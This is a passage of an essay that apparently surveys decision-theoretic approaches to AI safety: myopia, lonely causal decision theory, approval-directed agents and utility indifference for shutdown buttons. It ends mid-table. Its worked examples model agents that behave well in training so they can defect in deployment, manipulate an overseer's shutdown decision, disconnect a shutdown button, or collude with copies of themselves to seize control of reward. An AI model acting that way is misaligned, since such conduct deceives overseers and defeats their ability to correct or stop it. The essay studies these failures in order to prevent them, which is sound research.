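Philosophers disagree about the probabilities when the predictor is fallible. Cooper and his co-authors give the example of a predictor who is right 75% of the time. We can model this predictor as tossing a coin to decide whether to run a simulation of the agent or fill the box at random. Some philosophers would have the agent divide its belief equally between the two results of the toss, and then equally between the copies of itself within each, which gives a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. Others would count the expected number of copies, which gives 1/3, but the agent one-boxes under either method.

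The access example works in a similar way. We can model a 90% accurate overseer as running a simulation with probability 0.8 and otherwise tossing a coin. The agent's chance of being the simulation is then 0.4 or 4/9, depending on how it is calculated. Complying in the simulation secures access worth at least 10, while misuse by the real agent adds at most 1. Even with the lower probability, complying is better by at least 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. This assumes that a simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. If the overseer simulates the agent with access already granted, having access doesn't prove that the agent is real, so it may comply even then.

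Cooper and colleagues prove that the approach generalises. If the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, there are beliefs the agent could hold about its own location under which CDT permits the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. CDT may also permit worse policies. The approach can fail if the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly, for example if an overseer grants access only above some exact probability of compliance. It also makes the agent's good conduct depend on its belief about whether it is real, which a designer may find hard to control.

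### Approval-directed agents

In the access example, the agent's payoff comes from what it does with the records. Many artificial agents learn instead from a score that somebody gives their actions. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates how highly a person would rate each possible act if she considered it at length, then takes the act with the highest expected rating. One claimed advantage is that this agent can leave questions about decision theory to the person who rates it, while an agent built to pursue a goal may be unable to correct a bad choice of decision theory.

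Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, works out when this is true. He intends the approval-directed agent as a model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose acts that bring high reward, with the reward function in the role of the overseer. His model has four steps:

1. The agent takes an act, a.
2. The overseer sees the act and may also observe something about the world, o. She knows everything the agent knows, and may have additional information, e, about how to calculate the score.
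3. She gives the agent a score R, equal to the expected value of a utility function U that represents what the designers want.
4. The agent, anticipating this, has chosen the act with the highest expected score.

Scoring by expected value avoids a mistake that Arbital illustrates with a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. If the overseer knew whether the bridge was safe, she might score the best act 1 and every other act 0. The agent would then drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best act. These scores would ignore how much worse a collapse is than a needless delay.

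The overseer and the agent each use a decision theory. The overseer can calculate the score as E[U | e, a, o], treating the act as evidence, or as E[U | e, do(a), o], treating it as set from outside. The agent can likewise maximise E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)].

An overseer who believes in CDT accepts that, once the agent has acted, the evidential formula gives the more accurate estimate of how much utility it has achieved. If the agent has taken both of Newcomb's boxes, she too expects the opaque one to be empty. But the agent chooses its act by predicting her score, so accurate scoring may lead it to choose as EDT recommends. To get the choice she considers right, she may have to give scores she knows are inaccurate.

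Which decision theory prevails depends on what the evaluator bases the score on. Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem, both with the usual payoffs and a 90% accurate predictor.

If the overseer sees how much money the agent has made and scores it accordingly, her decision theory no longer matters, because once she has counted the money, she learns nothing more about the amount from the agent's act. An agent following EDT expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 from taking one box and 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 from taking both, so it takes only one. An agent following CDT treats the contents as fixed and takes both.

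Now suppose someone invests the money secretly and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If she treats the act as evidence, she scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Then even a CDT agent takes one box, because its act causes her score, even though it does not affect whether the box is full. If she treats the act as set from outside and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, she scores one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000. Both kinds of agent then take both boxes.

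| What she bases the score on | How she treats the act | Agent following EDT | Agent following CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either way | One box | Both boxes |
| The act | As evidence | One box | One box |
| The act | As set from outside | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Oesterheld proves the pattern for Newcomb-like problems in general. When only the act affects the score, no hidden common cause links the two, so conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same expected score. The agent's own decision theory then makes no difference. He therefore advises designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer to have her assign the score before she observes anything new about the world, though this makes the score less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the act and its results, designers need to make sure that she and the agent use the same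 decision theory.

These results cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world. They apply to EDT and CDT but not FDT, though Oesterheld expects them to extend to FDT if we add suitable links for agents that run the same algorithm. We can learn little from them about manipulation, because an overseer who knows everything the agent knows and calculates correctly is hard to mislead. Real evaluators are easier to influence. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents that care only about the present, considers an agent planning to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. Reading the novel may persuade the overseer to approve, but if she doesn't read it, she will be worse at judging what would happen once it was published.

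### What learning agents settle on

Oesterheld leaves out learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines it in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its acts. Its example is a self-driving car. If the car alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which to expect, careful driving may give better results. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they are careful, other drivers may cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the gain in safety.

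Bell and his co-authors study value-based learners. Such an agent keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each act and mostly chooses the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to p, the agent's probability of taking only that box. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Two-boxing is always better by 5, but the average reward for the policy as a whole is

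p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10.

The learner can't settle there if it keeps trying both acts. Bell and colleagues prove that if its estimates become accurate and it increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, once the environment has adjusted to it, no act would do better than the ones it chooses. The only such policy here is always to take both boxes, which earns 5.

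The theorem applies to the access example. Suppose the overseer samples the agent's policy and misreads the sample 10% of the time. If the policy complies with probability c, she grants access with probability 0.1 + 0.8c. The agent learns by comparing acts, and misuse earns 10% more than compliance whatever c is, so the agent can settle only on always misusing the records, for an average reward of 1.1. Always complying would have earned 9, because the overseer would have predicted compliance more often and so granted access more often.

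A learner that stops experimenting early may settle on compliance because it never discovers that misuse brings more reward. For such learners, Bell and his co-authors prove only that the acts the policy still takes must be equally good. The outcome also changes if the overseer can foresee each act, including the result of any random choice the agent makes. Compliance would then be followed by an average reward of 9 and misuse by 1.1, so an ordinary learner would come to comply. Bell and his co-authors think it is more realistic for AI that the overseer predicts the policy rather than each act, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly while people who know its source code can predict the probabilities it uses.

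Some learners never settle on a policy. In the problem Death in Damascus, an agent must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict its policy, waits in the city where he expects to find it. The best policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always picks the act with the highest estimated value can't do this, so its policy never converges. Bell and his co-authors also simulated an agent that chooses more randomly at first and gradually becomes more decisive. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is only half as bad, it reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided that its randomness declined slowly enough. They also construct a problem with three acts in which such an agent almost surely never converges.

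### How correlation undoes short-sightedness

One proposal for making agents safe is to make them myopic, so that they care only about the present step. An agent that deceives its overseers often gives up reward now to gain more later, for example by behaving well in training so that people will deploy it. A myopic agent seems to have no motive to do this. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a simple case to show how reasoning about correlation can restore the motive.

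In each episode of training, an agent may press a button. Pressing it gives the agent 1 unit of reward now and reduces the reward of the agent in the next episode by 10. The designers want the agent to press, because refraining would sacrifice present reward for the future. A myopic agent following CDT presses, since it gains 1 whatever anyone else does.

Now suppose that the agents in successive episodes reason alike and know it. If this agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. So it refrains, even though it doesn't care about its successor. The agents don't have to be identical. If the predecessor makes the same choice with probability s, pressing is worth 1 − 10s and refraining is worth −10(1 − s), so an agent following EDT refrains once s exceeds 55%. If that agent knew what its predecessor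 did, it would again have a reason to press. An agent following FDT might still refrain, because its predecessor's choice depended on the policy they share.

The same reasoning leads an agent to comply in the access example, which makes it hard for designers to get the benefit without the risk. The overseer gains in that example because she makes the prediction. In the button case, the agent is correlated with its own predecessors, and people are left out. The payoffs would also fit two copies of an agent that must check each other's work, where each gains 1 by reporting the other's misconduct and loses 10 if the other reports it. Copies following CDT would report each other, while copies following EDT or FDT would keep quiet.

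Uncertainty about its position can have a similar effect even on an agent that considers only what its actions cause. Suppose that pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it has reached. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, its expected loss exceeds the gain of 1, so it refrains. In another of the essay's cases, one button ends the environment and gives the present agent 1, while another takes 1 from it and gives the previous agent 10. An agent might benefit its predecessor because it suspects that the predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. A deployed system that reasoned like this might defer to the values of its earlier versions when it was meant to defer to its designers.

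The essay suggests a "dumb" decision theory as the remedy. An agent following it would defect against copies of itself, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, break any bargain that rests on correlation, and never doubt who or where it is. It would also never turn itself into an agent that reasons differently, or build one. CDT meets most of these demands but not the last, because a CDT agent does worse than an FDT agent in many of these problems and so has a reason to change how it will decide in future. LCDT also aims at a kind of short-sightedness, by removing the agent's influence on all other decisions from its model. A commenter on the essay objected that an agent's certainty about its position would not be enough, because it could be certain that it was in a simulation. The commenter thought designers would have to instil a much more specific belief about the agent's origins, and doubted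 that they could do so precisely enough.

Training might produce something close to CDT without anyone designing it. Another comment on the essay argues that policy-gradient training, which makes acts more likely when they lead to high reward, teaches reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. Training that selected among whole policies might favour collusion instead. Proponents of FDT could answer that their agents earn more in such problems. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who maximise expected utility, calculated with correlations included, will not necessarily acquire more resources or be favoured by selection.

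Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning in theory selects for CDT, but puts little trust in that conclusion. It considers a system in which each action aims only at the reward that follows it. A single action could hardly seize control of the reward system, so many would have to cooperate, and the later ones would have to reward the earlier ones after succeeding. This resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. A traveller following CDT would not pay, since he would already be safe. But an action with full control of the reward system could reward the others while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight regard for them, or a habit of accepting deals that require little and return a lot, might be enough to make it do so. Redwood Research therefore considers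 such collusion quite plausible, although each action would still have an incentive to leave the risk of getting caught to the others.

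## Ignoring every effect that passes through another agent

An agent that cares only about its present reward may still cooperate with its past and future versions, so this kind of short-sightedness does not reliably prevent deception. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a different kind, called lonely causal decision theory (LCDT). An LCDT agent may plan far ahead, but when it compares its options, it ignores everything an option would achieve by changing another agent's decision.

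Shimi and Hubinger would have preferred to forbid deception itself, but they had no sufficiently precise definition and doubted that people could enforce the ban. For example, an AI painter could probably find an obscure picture to copy more easily than its judges could show that it had copied one. So they looked for a broader restriction that would rule out deception along with some harmless behaviour. They considered limiting how far ahead the agent plans, but had no idea how to choose a limit short enough to prevent deception and long enough to keep the agent useful.

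### The procedure

LCDT needs a causal diagram that marks every node representing an agent's decision, whether the agent is a person or a program. To choose an act, an LCDT agent takes four steps:

1. It finds every path of arrows from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones.
2. It cuts the last arrow in each path, which is the one that enters the other decision.
3. It gives each cut decision a fixed probability distribution. To do this it takes a prior over its own act, predicts what the other agent would do after each act, and averages those predictions with the prior as weights.
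4. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility in the edited diagram.

The edits apply only while the agent is choosing. At other times it can keep an accurate model of how people respond to it and improve that model with experience. In the discussion below the essay, Hubinger says the agent should know the missing links exist but not care about them.

In the overseer example the only other decision is the overseer's, so the agent cuts the arrow from its act to her decision about the button. If m(a) is the prior probability of act a, the agent plans as if she will press with probability

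Q = Σ m(a) × Pr(press | do(A = a)).

With equal weight on the three acts, Q is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5, whichever act the agent then considers.

| Act | Expected utility under CDT | Expected utility under LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 7 | 7 |
| Reassure | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Alarm | 4.1 | 6.5 |

The agent leaves her alone, because reassuring or alarming her lowers the value by 0.5 and appears to achieve nothing. A different prior would lead to the same choice. If the agent put all its weight on Reassure, Q would be 0.1, and the values would be 9.4 for leaving her alone and 8.9 for each of the other two actions.

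The prior can matter when the value of an act depends on what the other agent decides. Suppose the agent could start a job that gains it 3 if it is still running at the end and loses it 3 if the overseer has shut it down. With Q at 0.5, the job is worth 0 on average. It is worth 2.4 if the prior puts all its weight on Reassure, and −2.4 if it puts all its weight on Alarm. Shimi and Hubinger say they don't know how to calculate the right prior, but they find that the choice of prior makes no difference in their test problems.

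LCDT removes only effects, so it doesn't help with decisions that the overseer has already made. In the access example, she decides on Monday, so no arrow runs from Tuesday's program to her decision. With no arrow to cut, the agent reasons as CDT does and misuses the records. For the same reason, it defects against copies of itself. Designers may want this when the alternative is collusion.

### Imitating a person

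Shimi and Hubinger first considered testing LCDT on Newcomb's problem and its relatives, but these did not show how much ability an agent would lose by becoming less deceptive. They instead used small problems modelled on AI training. In the simplest, a human chooses act a with probability 1/4 and act b with probability 3/4, and the agent gets 1 if it chooses the same act. The agent should always choose b, for an average of 0.75. An LCDT agent does this because its act has no effect on the human, which leaves no causal link for LCDT to cut.

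A repeated version tempts the agent to fail on purpose. In each of the first n − 1 rounds, the agent knows what the human will do and gets 1 for doing the same. In the last round, a match is worth L. If the agent has failed in every earlier round, the human copies its last act, so they are certain to match. Otherwise the human picks one of two acts at random, and they match half the time. Imitating the human throughout is worth

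(n − 1) + L/2,

while failing in all the early rounds is worth L. Failing is therefore better whenever L exceeds 2(n − 1). Shimi and Hubinger set L at 2n, which makes failing better by exactly 1 however many rounds there are. With five rounds, the agent expects 9 from imitating and 10 from failing.

Agents following CDT or EDT fail on purpose. An LCDT agent cuts the arrows from its early acts to the human's last decision and to its own later decisions. In each early round it then calculates that imitating gains it 1 and changes nothing else, so it imitates. It ends up with 9 and is indifferent between its options in the last round.

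In other problems, the agent can change its own program. In one, it has to imitate HCH, a hypothetical arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies. The agent contains a model of HCH, which it can also modify. A CDT agent makes the model always give the same answer, so that it is easy to imitate. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in self-modification, because any benefit would come through its own later decisions or those of the people in the model. Shimi and Hubinger expect it to change nothing, since that takes the least effort.

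Hubinger argues that the agent also never has a reason to stop using LCDT, because changing its later decisions would accomplish nothing, judged by LCDT.

### When to defect

Shimi and Hubinger's other test of deception is the (N, M)-deception problem. An agent passes through N training nodes and then M deployment nodes, but it can't tell which kind it has reached and it forgets the nodes it has passed. At each node it can cooperate or defect. Defecting ends the run, and gives the agent 1 in training, because an overseer is watching, or 4 in deployment, where nobody is watching. Cooperating moves it on to the next node, or gives it 0 if it is at the last one.

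The designers want this agent to defect every time because it stands to gain from a late betrayal, and they would rather find that out in training. An agent that shared their aims would always cooperate.

Suppose there is one node of each kind and the agent defects with probability p. Its expected payoff is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p × 4 = 5p − 4p².

This is highest at p = 5/8, where it is about 1.56, while always defecting gives only 1. Shimi and Hubinger give 1/3 as the answer that most analyses reach for a CDT agent. That is the answer to the puzzle they based the problem on, the absent-minded driver, in which a driver can't tell which of two motorway exits he has reached. He gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. If he leaves with probability p, he expects 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/3. The deception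 problem rewards early defection and gives nothing for never defecting, so its best probability is higher.

CDT agents may still have trouble settling on an answer, because they may face the same choice twice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that when CDT evaluates a different act at the current node, it holds the agent's behaviour at every other node fixed. An agent that always defected would know it was at the training node, since it would never get past it. It would then reason that it could cooperate once, defect at the next node as usual, and get 4 instead of 1. An agent at p = 5/8 has no such reason to change, provided it weights the two nodes by how often it expects to reach them.

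With these payoffs, the best probability of defecting falls when there are many more deployment nodes than training nodes, although the essay also suggests it might approach 1. The best probability is about 0.24 with one training node and ten deployment nodes, because an agent with many chances to defect doesn't need to take each one often. Neither correction affects the main point that the agent does best by sometimes cooperating in training so that it can defect later.

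An LCDT agent thinks it can't influence the overseer's decision. In training, its act matters only through that decision, so the agent is indifferent, but in deployment it does better by defecting. It therefore defects everywhere, and the overseer catches it at the first node. This result depends partly on the fixed prior, because an agent that was certain it always defected would conclude that it must be in training, and would have no preference.

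In the comments, Hubinger says LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training. Developers could then keep adjusting the agent until it did the right thing in training, without worrying that it was pretending. Training would still need to include the kinds of opportunity the agent would meet later.

### Other ways to cut the diagram

Shimi and Hubinger also tried several variants and found LCDT better than any of them. One family, LCDT[N], keeps the agent's influence on the first N decisions along each path and removes its influence on later ones. LCDT[0] is LCDT, and as N grows the theory approaches CDT. The table gives the choice each variant makes in the overseer example. Where a prior is needed, the three acts have equal weight.

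| Variant | How it differs from LCDT | Choice and its estimated value | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCDT[1] | Keeps influence on the next decision in each path | Reassure, 8.9 | Fails on purpose in repeated imitation |
| Symmetric CDT | Cuts the links between all decisions, including those between other agents | Leave, 7 | Cannot model agents that influence each other, as in HCH |
| Nash LCDT | Assumes, after cutting, that other agents do whatever is worst for it | Leave, 4 | Indifferent in several of the problems |
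| Nash CDT | Cuts nothing, but assumes that other agents see its act and respond in the worst way | Leave, 4 | Even more pessimistic than Nash LCDT |

The result for LCDT[1] shows that the original problem returns if an agent counts even one step of its influence. The overseer's decision is the first one the agent's act can affect, so such an agent reassures her.

### Requests, approval and longer plans

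The drawback of LCDT is easiest to see when the agent's job depends on another person's choice. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent wouldn't ask someone to open a door. It would also see no point in warning a driver about ice on a bridge. If a person approves or rejects the agent's answers, the agent is indifferent between right and wrong ones, because it believes its answer can't affect that person's decision. If a program instead computes the approval directly from the answer, the agent chooses the right one.

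In a comment on the essay, Koen Holtman, who has designed other agents that plan with altered models, makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning. When a person supplies the reward, every policy looks equally good to an LCDT agent, so it can't do useful work. If the reward comes from a sensor that the agent doesn't treat as another agent, LCDT may perform very well. The agent would have less reason to deceive or control bystanders, but it would also be worse at anticipating their reactions to it.

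Plans with several steps are also difficult for the agent, because it thinks it can't influence its own later decisions. Suppose that starting a factory costs 1 and a later decision to finish it brings in 10. The agent starts only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it will later decide to finish. It therefore won't start if its prior is that it will do nothing after the present moment, but it may if its prior is that it will carry on as before. One commenter on the essay worried that designers would have to choose between an agent too limited to think a problem through and an agent that makes long-term plans again. Shimi called this a fair concern about LCDT agents that solve problems directly.

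As the factory example shows, an LCDT agent can still care about the distant future, so long as its act can affect that future without going through someone's decision. Another commenter objected that "myopia" was a misleading name for this. Shimi suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia", which the commenter considered better but still misleading.

### Which parts of the world are agents

LCDT protects people only if the agent models their decisions as decisions. An agent could model a person as a large collection of cells, none of which makes decisions. Shimi and Hubinger accept that LCDT would then allow the agent to deceive that person. A commenter imagined such an agent concluding that it could never influence a person, but that certain inputs to a biological neural network produced results it wanted.

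Holtman points to a more ordinary version of the problem. A learned model may use a single variable for the state of a whole room, including the vases, the conveyor belts and the people. Someone would have to split that variable before the agent could cut the right arrows. He thinks imperfect labels would still suppress some kinds of manipulation. Shimi and Hubinger hope that systems trained on human writing will already have a concept of agency, since so much of that writing depends on it. They also suggest teaching the agent to label things as people do, because people tend to see agents where there are none, which would be the safer mistake.

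Even with perfect labels, the agent can still change what a person's decision does. Joe Collman, another commenter, gives the example of an agent that swaps the wiring of two buttons. The person makes the same choice she would have made anyway but gets the opposite result. In the overseer example, suppose the agent could disconnect the shutdown button at a loss of 0.5. It would then get 10 whether or not she pressed, so disconnecting would be worth 9.5, compared with 7 for leaving her alone. LCDT leaves this benefit in the model because it comes through the wiring, so the agent would disconnect the button.

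Shimi replies that this is open misconduct, not deception. The agent sees no benefit in hiding what it did because it doesn't believe that hiding it would change anyone's decision. Collman agrees that the agent would not try to hide the change, but adds that it would have no reason to report it either. He worries more that if developers corrected every case of rewiring they noticed, only the cases they missed would remain.

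### Planning with a model that is wrong on purpose

Holtman treats LCDT as an example of counterfactual planning, his name for a design in which the agent works out the best act in an altered model of the world and then performs it in the real one. The agent starts with the most accurate model it can make. It then cuts arrows to produce a second model, which predicts other agents' decisions less accurately, and uses that one to plan. In causal influence diagrams, a variable has an instrumental control incentive when the agent could gain utility by influencing it, and the edit removes this incentive from other agents' decisions. Holtman also relates the result to the indifference that Soares and colleagues tried to produce by adding a compensating term to the agent's utility.

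His comparison shows several choices that LCDT leaves open. The first model might come from machine learning, a programmer or both. Designers could also choose whether the prior over the agent's own act takes account of what happened before the decision, and use that choice to trade safety against performance. It might also be simpler to keep the arrows into a person's decision, cut the arrows out of it, and add a new node that predicts her decision from events before the agent's act.

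Collman's main objection is that the altered model can contradict itself. Suppose an agent meets a man flying a kite, and can either remark on the weather or burn the kite. The man can move the kite left, move it right or wave his arms in anger. The agent's prior gives a 10% chance that it will burn the kite, so it thinks there is a 90% chance the man will have all three options. When it considers burning the kite, it has to keep that 90% fixed. It can either conclude that burning the kite does nothing, or believe both that the kite is almost certainly gone and that the man is probably still flying it.

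Collman thinks this problem extends to nearly everything an agent might do, because almost any act changes somebody's options at least slightly. To be consistent, an agent that believed it influenced nobody would have to believe that it influenced nothing. Holtman thinks the model would still produce an answer, predicting a man going through the motions of flying a kite, perhaps holding a string attached to nothing. But he accepts that there is a risk that a model this strange will lead to strange or dangerous acts. His own designs usually alter only the software that the agent believes it is running, which gives a more plausible model.

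LCDT's results can also depend on how someone draws the diagram. Collman considers an agent that could delete itself to free disk space. The agent expects a gain and may delete itself if an arrow runs directly from the deletion to free space, but it expects no gain if the arrow runs through its future behaviour. The two diagrams might describe the same facts, but they lead to different decisions once the agent cuts its arrows.

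Hubinger was willing to accept an inconsistent model, because the inconsistency appears only at the moment of decision and the agent learns about the world separately. He argued that if the agent was going to delete itself, it would do so in training, where developers could see and correct the mistake. Collman granted that such an agent would not be deceptive but doubted that developers could get it to behave well. An agent that ignores its effects on people will accept terrible effects on them for a tiny gain elsewhere.

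The overseer example supports his point. Suppose that alarming her costs the agent nothing and saves it 0.1 in electricity. It then values Alarm at 7.1 and Leave at 7, so it alarms her. Alarm is actually worth 4.7, because she will probably shut the agent down. The agent ignores its influence on her because it has no wish to influence her. If reassuring her had saved the electricity instead, the agent would have reassured her and unintentionally made her much less likely to press.

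### Goalkeepers and simulated copies

Holtman also doubted that LCDT removes every reason to exploit what people expect. He imagined a football-playing agent that is better at shooting to the left. It is so close to the goal that the goalkeeper has to move before she sees where the ball is going. If she expects a shot to the left and moves that way, the agent does better to shoot right, which Holtman counted as a form of deception.

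Shimi pointed out that the goalkeeper moves without seeing the agent's act, so LCDT has no arrow to cut and the agent's prior has no effect. He also doubted that the shot was deceptive, since it openly shows what the agent wants. Holtman accepted the first point and corrected his comment. Holtman's argument applies only to a series of shots in which the goalkeeper learns from earlier ones.

Some invented numbers illustrate his point. Suppose the agent scores 90% of the time when the goalkeeper goes the wrong way. When she guesses correctly, it scores with 50% of shots to the left and 30% of shots to the right. If experience has taught her to go left 80% of the time, shooting left scores 58% of the time and shooting right 78%, so the agent shoots right. Under LCDT, it would not shoot left in early rounds to mislead her, but it can still exploit what she has come to believe. Holtman suggested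 planning as if her expectations came from an agent that shot at random. The agent would then assume that she goes each way half the time. Shooting left would appear to score 70% of the time and shooting right 60%, so it would always shoot left. A goalkeeper who knew this could always go left too.

One commenter on the essay pointed out a different weakness by imagining a hostile agent that runs 1,000 copies of an LCDT agent and rewards each copy for a certain act. If the LCDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the copies or the original, it gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is a copy. In the overseer example, a reward of just over 0.5 would then make it choose Reassure or Alarm. LCDT does not protect against this, because a simple program can check the act and give the reward without making any decision. The commenter suggested giving the agent better beliefs about where it might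 be, or a different decision theory. The same kind of uncertainty makes some CDT agents cooperate with a predictor, but here someone who wants to misuse the agent is running the simulation.

### LCDT agents as simulators

Shimi and Hubinger don't expect an LCDT agent to be much use as a general assistant. They propose having it simulate another system, such as HCH, and give the answer that system would give. The agent's utility depends on how closely the two answers match. It can improve the match by changing its own answer, which involves nobody else's decision, but it sees no benefit in changing the system it simulates. A predictor without LCDT's restriction might try to make people easier to predict.

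The simulated system can still care about the future. If it would plan years ahead, the simulator has to work out those plans to predict its next act, but the simulator doesn't adopt its goals. Shimi argues that the simulator would therefore add no deception of its own. Its output might be deceptive if it were simulating a deceptive agent, but it would have no reason to hide how it produced that output, which might make its workings easier for researchers to study. Shimi and Hubinger also expect that such a simulator would need an explicit causal model of its subject, which would be easier to understand than an ordinary neural network trained to behave the same way.

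Collman questioned whether the model would be so easy to read. The agent only needs to run a model of HCH, not understand it, so the model might be as opaque as any network. Holtman worried that small errors in the model of a person might build up, because HCH consists of people consulting people. Collman thought this might be tolerable if the model included an accurate estimate of its own reliability, because the errors would then show up as uncertainty.

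Collman's more serious objection was that an accurate simulation of a person seems to be an agent as well. If the LCDT agent labels parts of its own simulation as agents, it will believe that it can't influence them and will make bad decisions about how to run or improve the simulation. If it doesn't label them, its test for agents is too weak and might also miss a real person. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. He hoped that the agent could simulate people without creating agents, which might be safer in any case, but he admitted that there might be no efficient way to do it. Collman also thought that most of the difficulty had moved to finding a simulation that was safe to imitate.

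### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

Later work has mostly considered LCDT for a narrower purpose, forecasting. When people act on a forecast they can make it come true, so a forecaster that aims for accuracy may have a reason to steer them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers giving a predictive model either CDT or LCDT. Under CDT, the model would ignore the correlation between its predictions and those of similar systems. Under LCDT, it would also ignore the direct effect of its predictions on other agents. But controlling which decision theory a model learns seems extremely difficult, and a predictive model may not have anything that could be called a decision theory.

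The idea came up again in April 2026 in Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, which proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from a system that optimizes only for rewards it will receive soon. For example, in August developers ask the system to predict its September forecast of a November election. In September they ask it to predict its October forecast, and in October they ask who will win. They score each of the first two answers against the next one, and the last answer against the result.

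Arun warns that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In his example, several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. It predicts that they will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that it can't risk falling behind, and speeds up. Arun mentions LCDT models as one possible remedy but says they have problems of their own and would need some modification.

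Suppose that companies speed up with probability 0.9 if a forecaster predicts a race, and with probability 0.2 if it predicts restraint. A forecaster that counts its influence expects to be right 90% of the time if it predicts a race and 80% if it predicts restraint, so it predicts a race. An LCDT forecaster treats the companies' decisions as unaffected by its forecast. If its prior assigns probability m to its own forecast being a race, it expects the companies to speed up with probability 0.2 + 0.7m, so it predicts a race if m is above about 0.43 and restraint if m is lower. LCDT removes the motive to steer the companies, but the forecast still affects them and now depends on a prior that someone has to choose.

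Research on a design called Scientist AI pursues a similar aim by changing how a predictor learns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards a prediction for what it brings about. This also bars developers from choosing between saved versions of the predictor by comparing the errors they make after deployment. Unlike an LCDT agent, the predictor can take full account of how people would respond to an act. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains that the predictor treats its own published output as set from outside, so the output is not evidence about the process that produced it.

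*AI Safety* (2026) claims that such training removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence. This approach doesn't require labelling agents or planning with a false model, but it works only if training produces a system without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses the objection that chance might still produce a dangerous predictor, or that a process inside it might come to pursue goals that training never rewarded.

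## Paying the agent so that the person's choice makes no difference to it

An LCDT agent ignores its influence on the overseer because it plans with a false model of her. Utility indifference leaves the agent's model accurate and instead changes its utility function. If the overseer presses the shutdown button, the agent receives extra utility to make up for being shut down.

### Armstrong's detonator

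The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to set off explosives that would destroy it at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that wanted to survive would take control of the explosives or the person before betraying anyone. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, this extra step would only complicate its plan and make failure more likely. It might still betray people, but it would probably leave the detonator alone, so they could still destroy it.

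Designers could try to give destruction the same value as a successful betrayal, but they would have to know what betrayal was worth to the AI. Armstrong's method calculates the adjustment from the AI's own utility function, u. Let X be an event that may or may not happen, and group together all the histories that are identical up to that point. Within a group, let U₁ be the AI's expected utility if X happens and U₀ its expected utility if X doesn't. Histories without X keep their old utility. In histories with X, the new utility is

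u − U₁ + U₀.

The average utility of the histories with X is now also U₀, so the AI gains nothing by making X more or less likely. The designers can do this without understanding u, as long as they can alter it.

Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement for X, because its probability stays constant. If the AI could work out in advance that X was certain, the formula would require the expected utility of histories it considers impossible, and calculating that means dividing zero by zero. A person's decision is less suitable for X because an agent may be able to influence and predict it.

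### The combined utility function

Soares and colleagues apply the method to a shutdown button. Their agent acts, sees whether the programmers press the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function, N, for its work, and a shutdown utility function, S, which rewards it for shutting down safely. If nobody presses, its utility is N. If somebody presses, its utility is S + f(a), where a is its first act and the payment is

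f(a) = E[N | no press, do(a)] − E[S | press, do(a)].

The first term gives the agent the normal utility it would have expected without a press. The second takes away what it expects to get from shutdown anyway. After a press, its expected utility is therefore

E[S | press, do(a)] + f(a) = E[N | no press, do(a)],

exactly what it expects without one. If p is the probability of a press, the value of the act is

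p × E[N | no press, do(a)] + (1 − p) × E[N | no press, do(a)] = E[N | no press, do(a)].

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent chooses the first act with the highest normal utility given that nobody presses. It knows how likely a press is, but it chooses the same first act as an ordinary maximiser of N that believed a press was impossible. If somebody presses, the agent still shuts down, because the payment depends only on its first act and can't affect which second act is best.

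In the overseer example, the payment is 6 for all three acts.

| Act | Utility without a press | Utility of shutdown before payment | Payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
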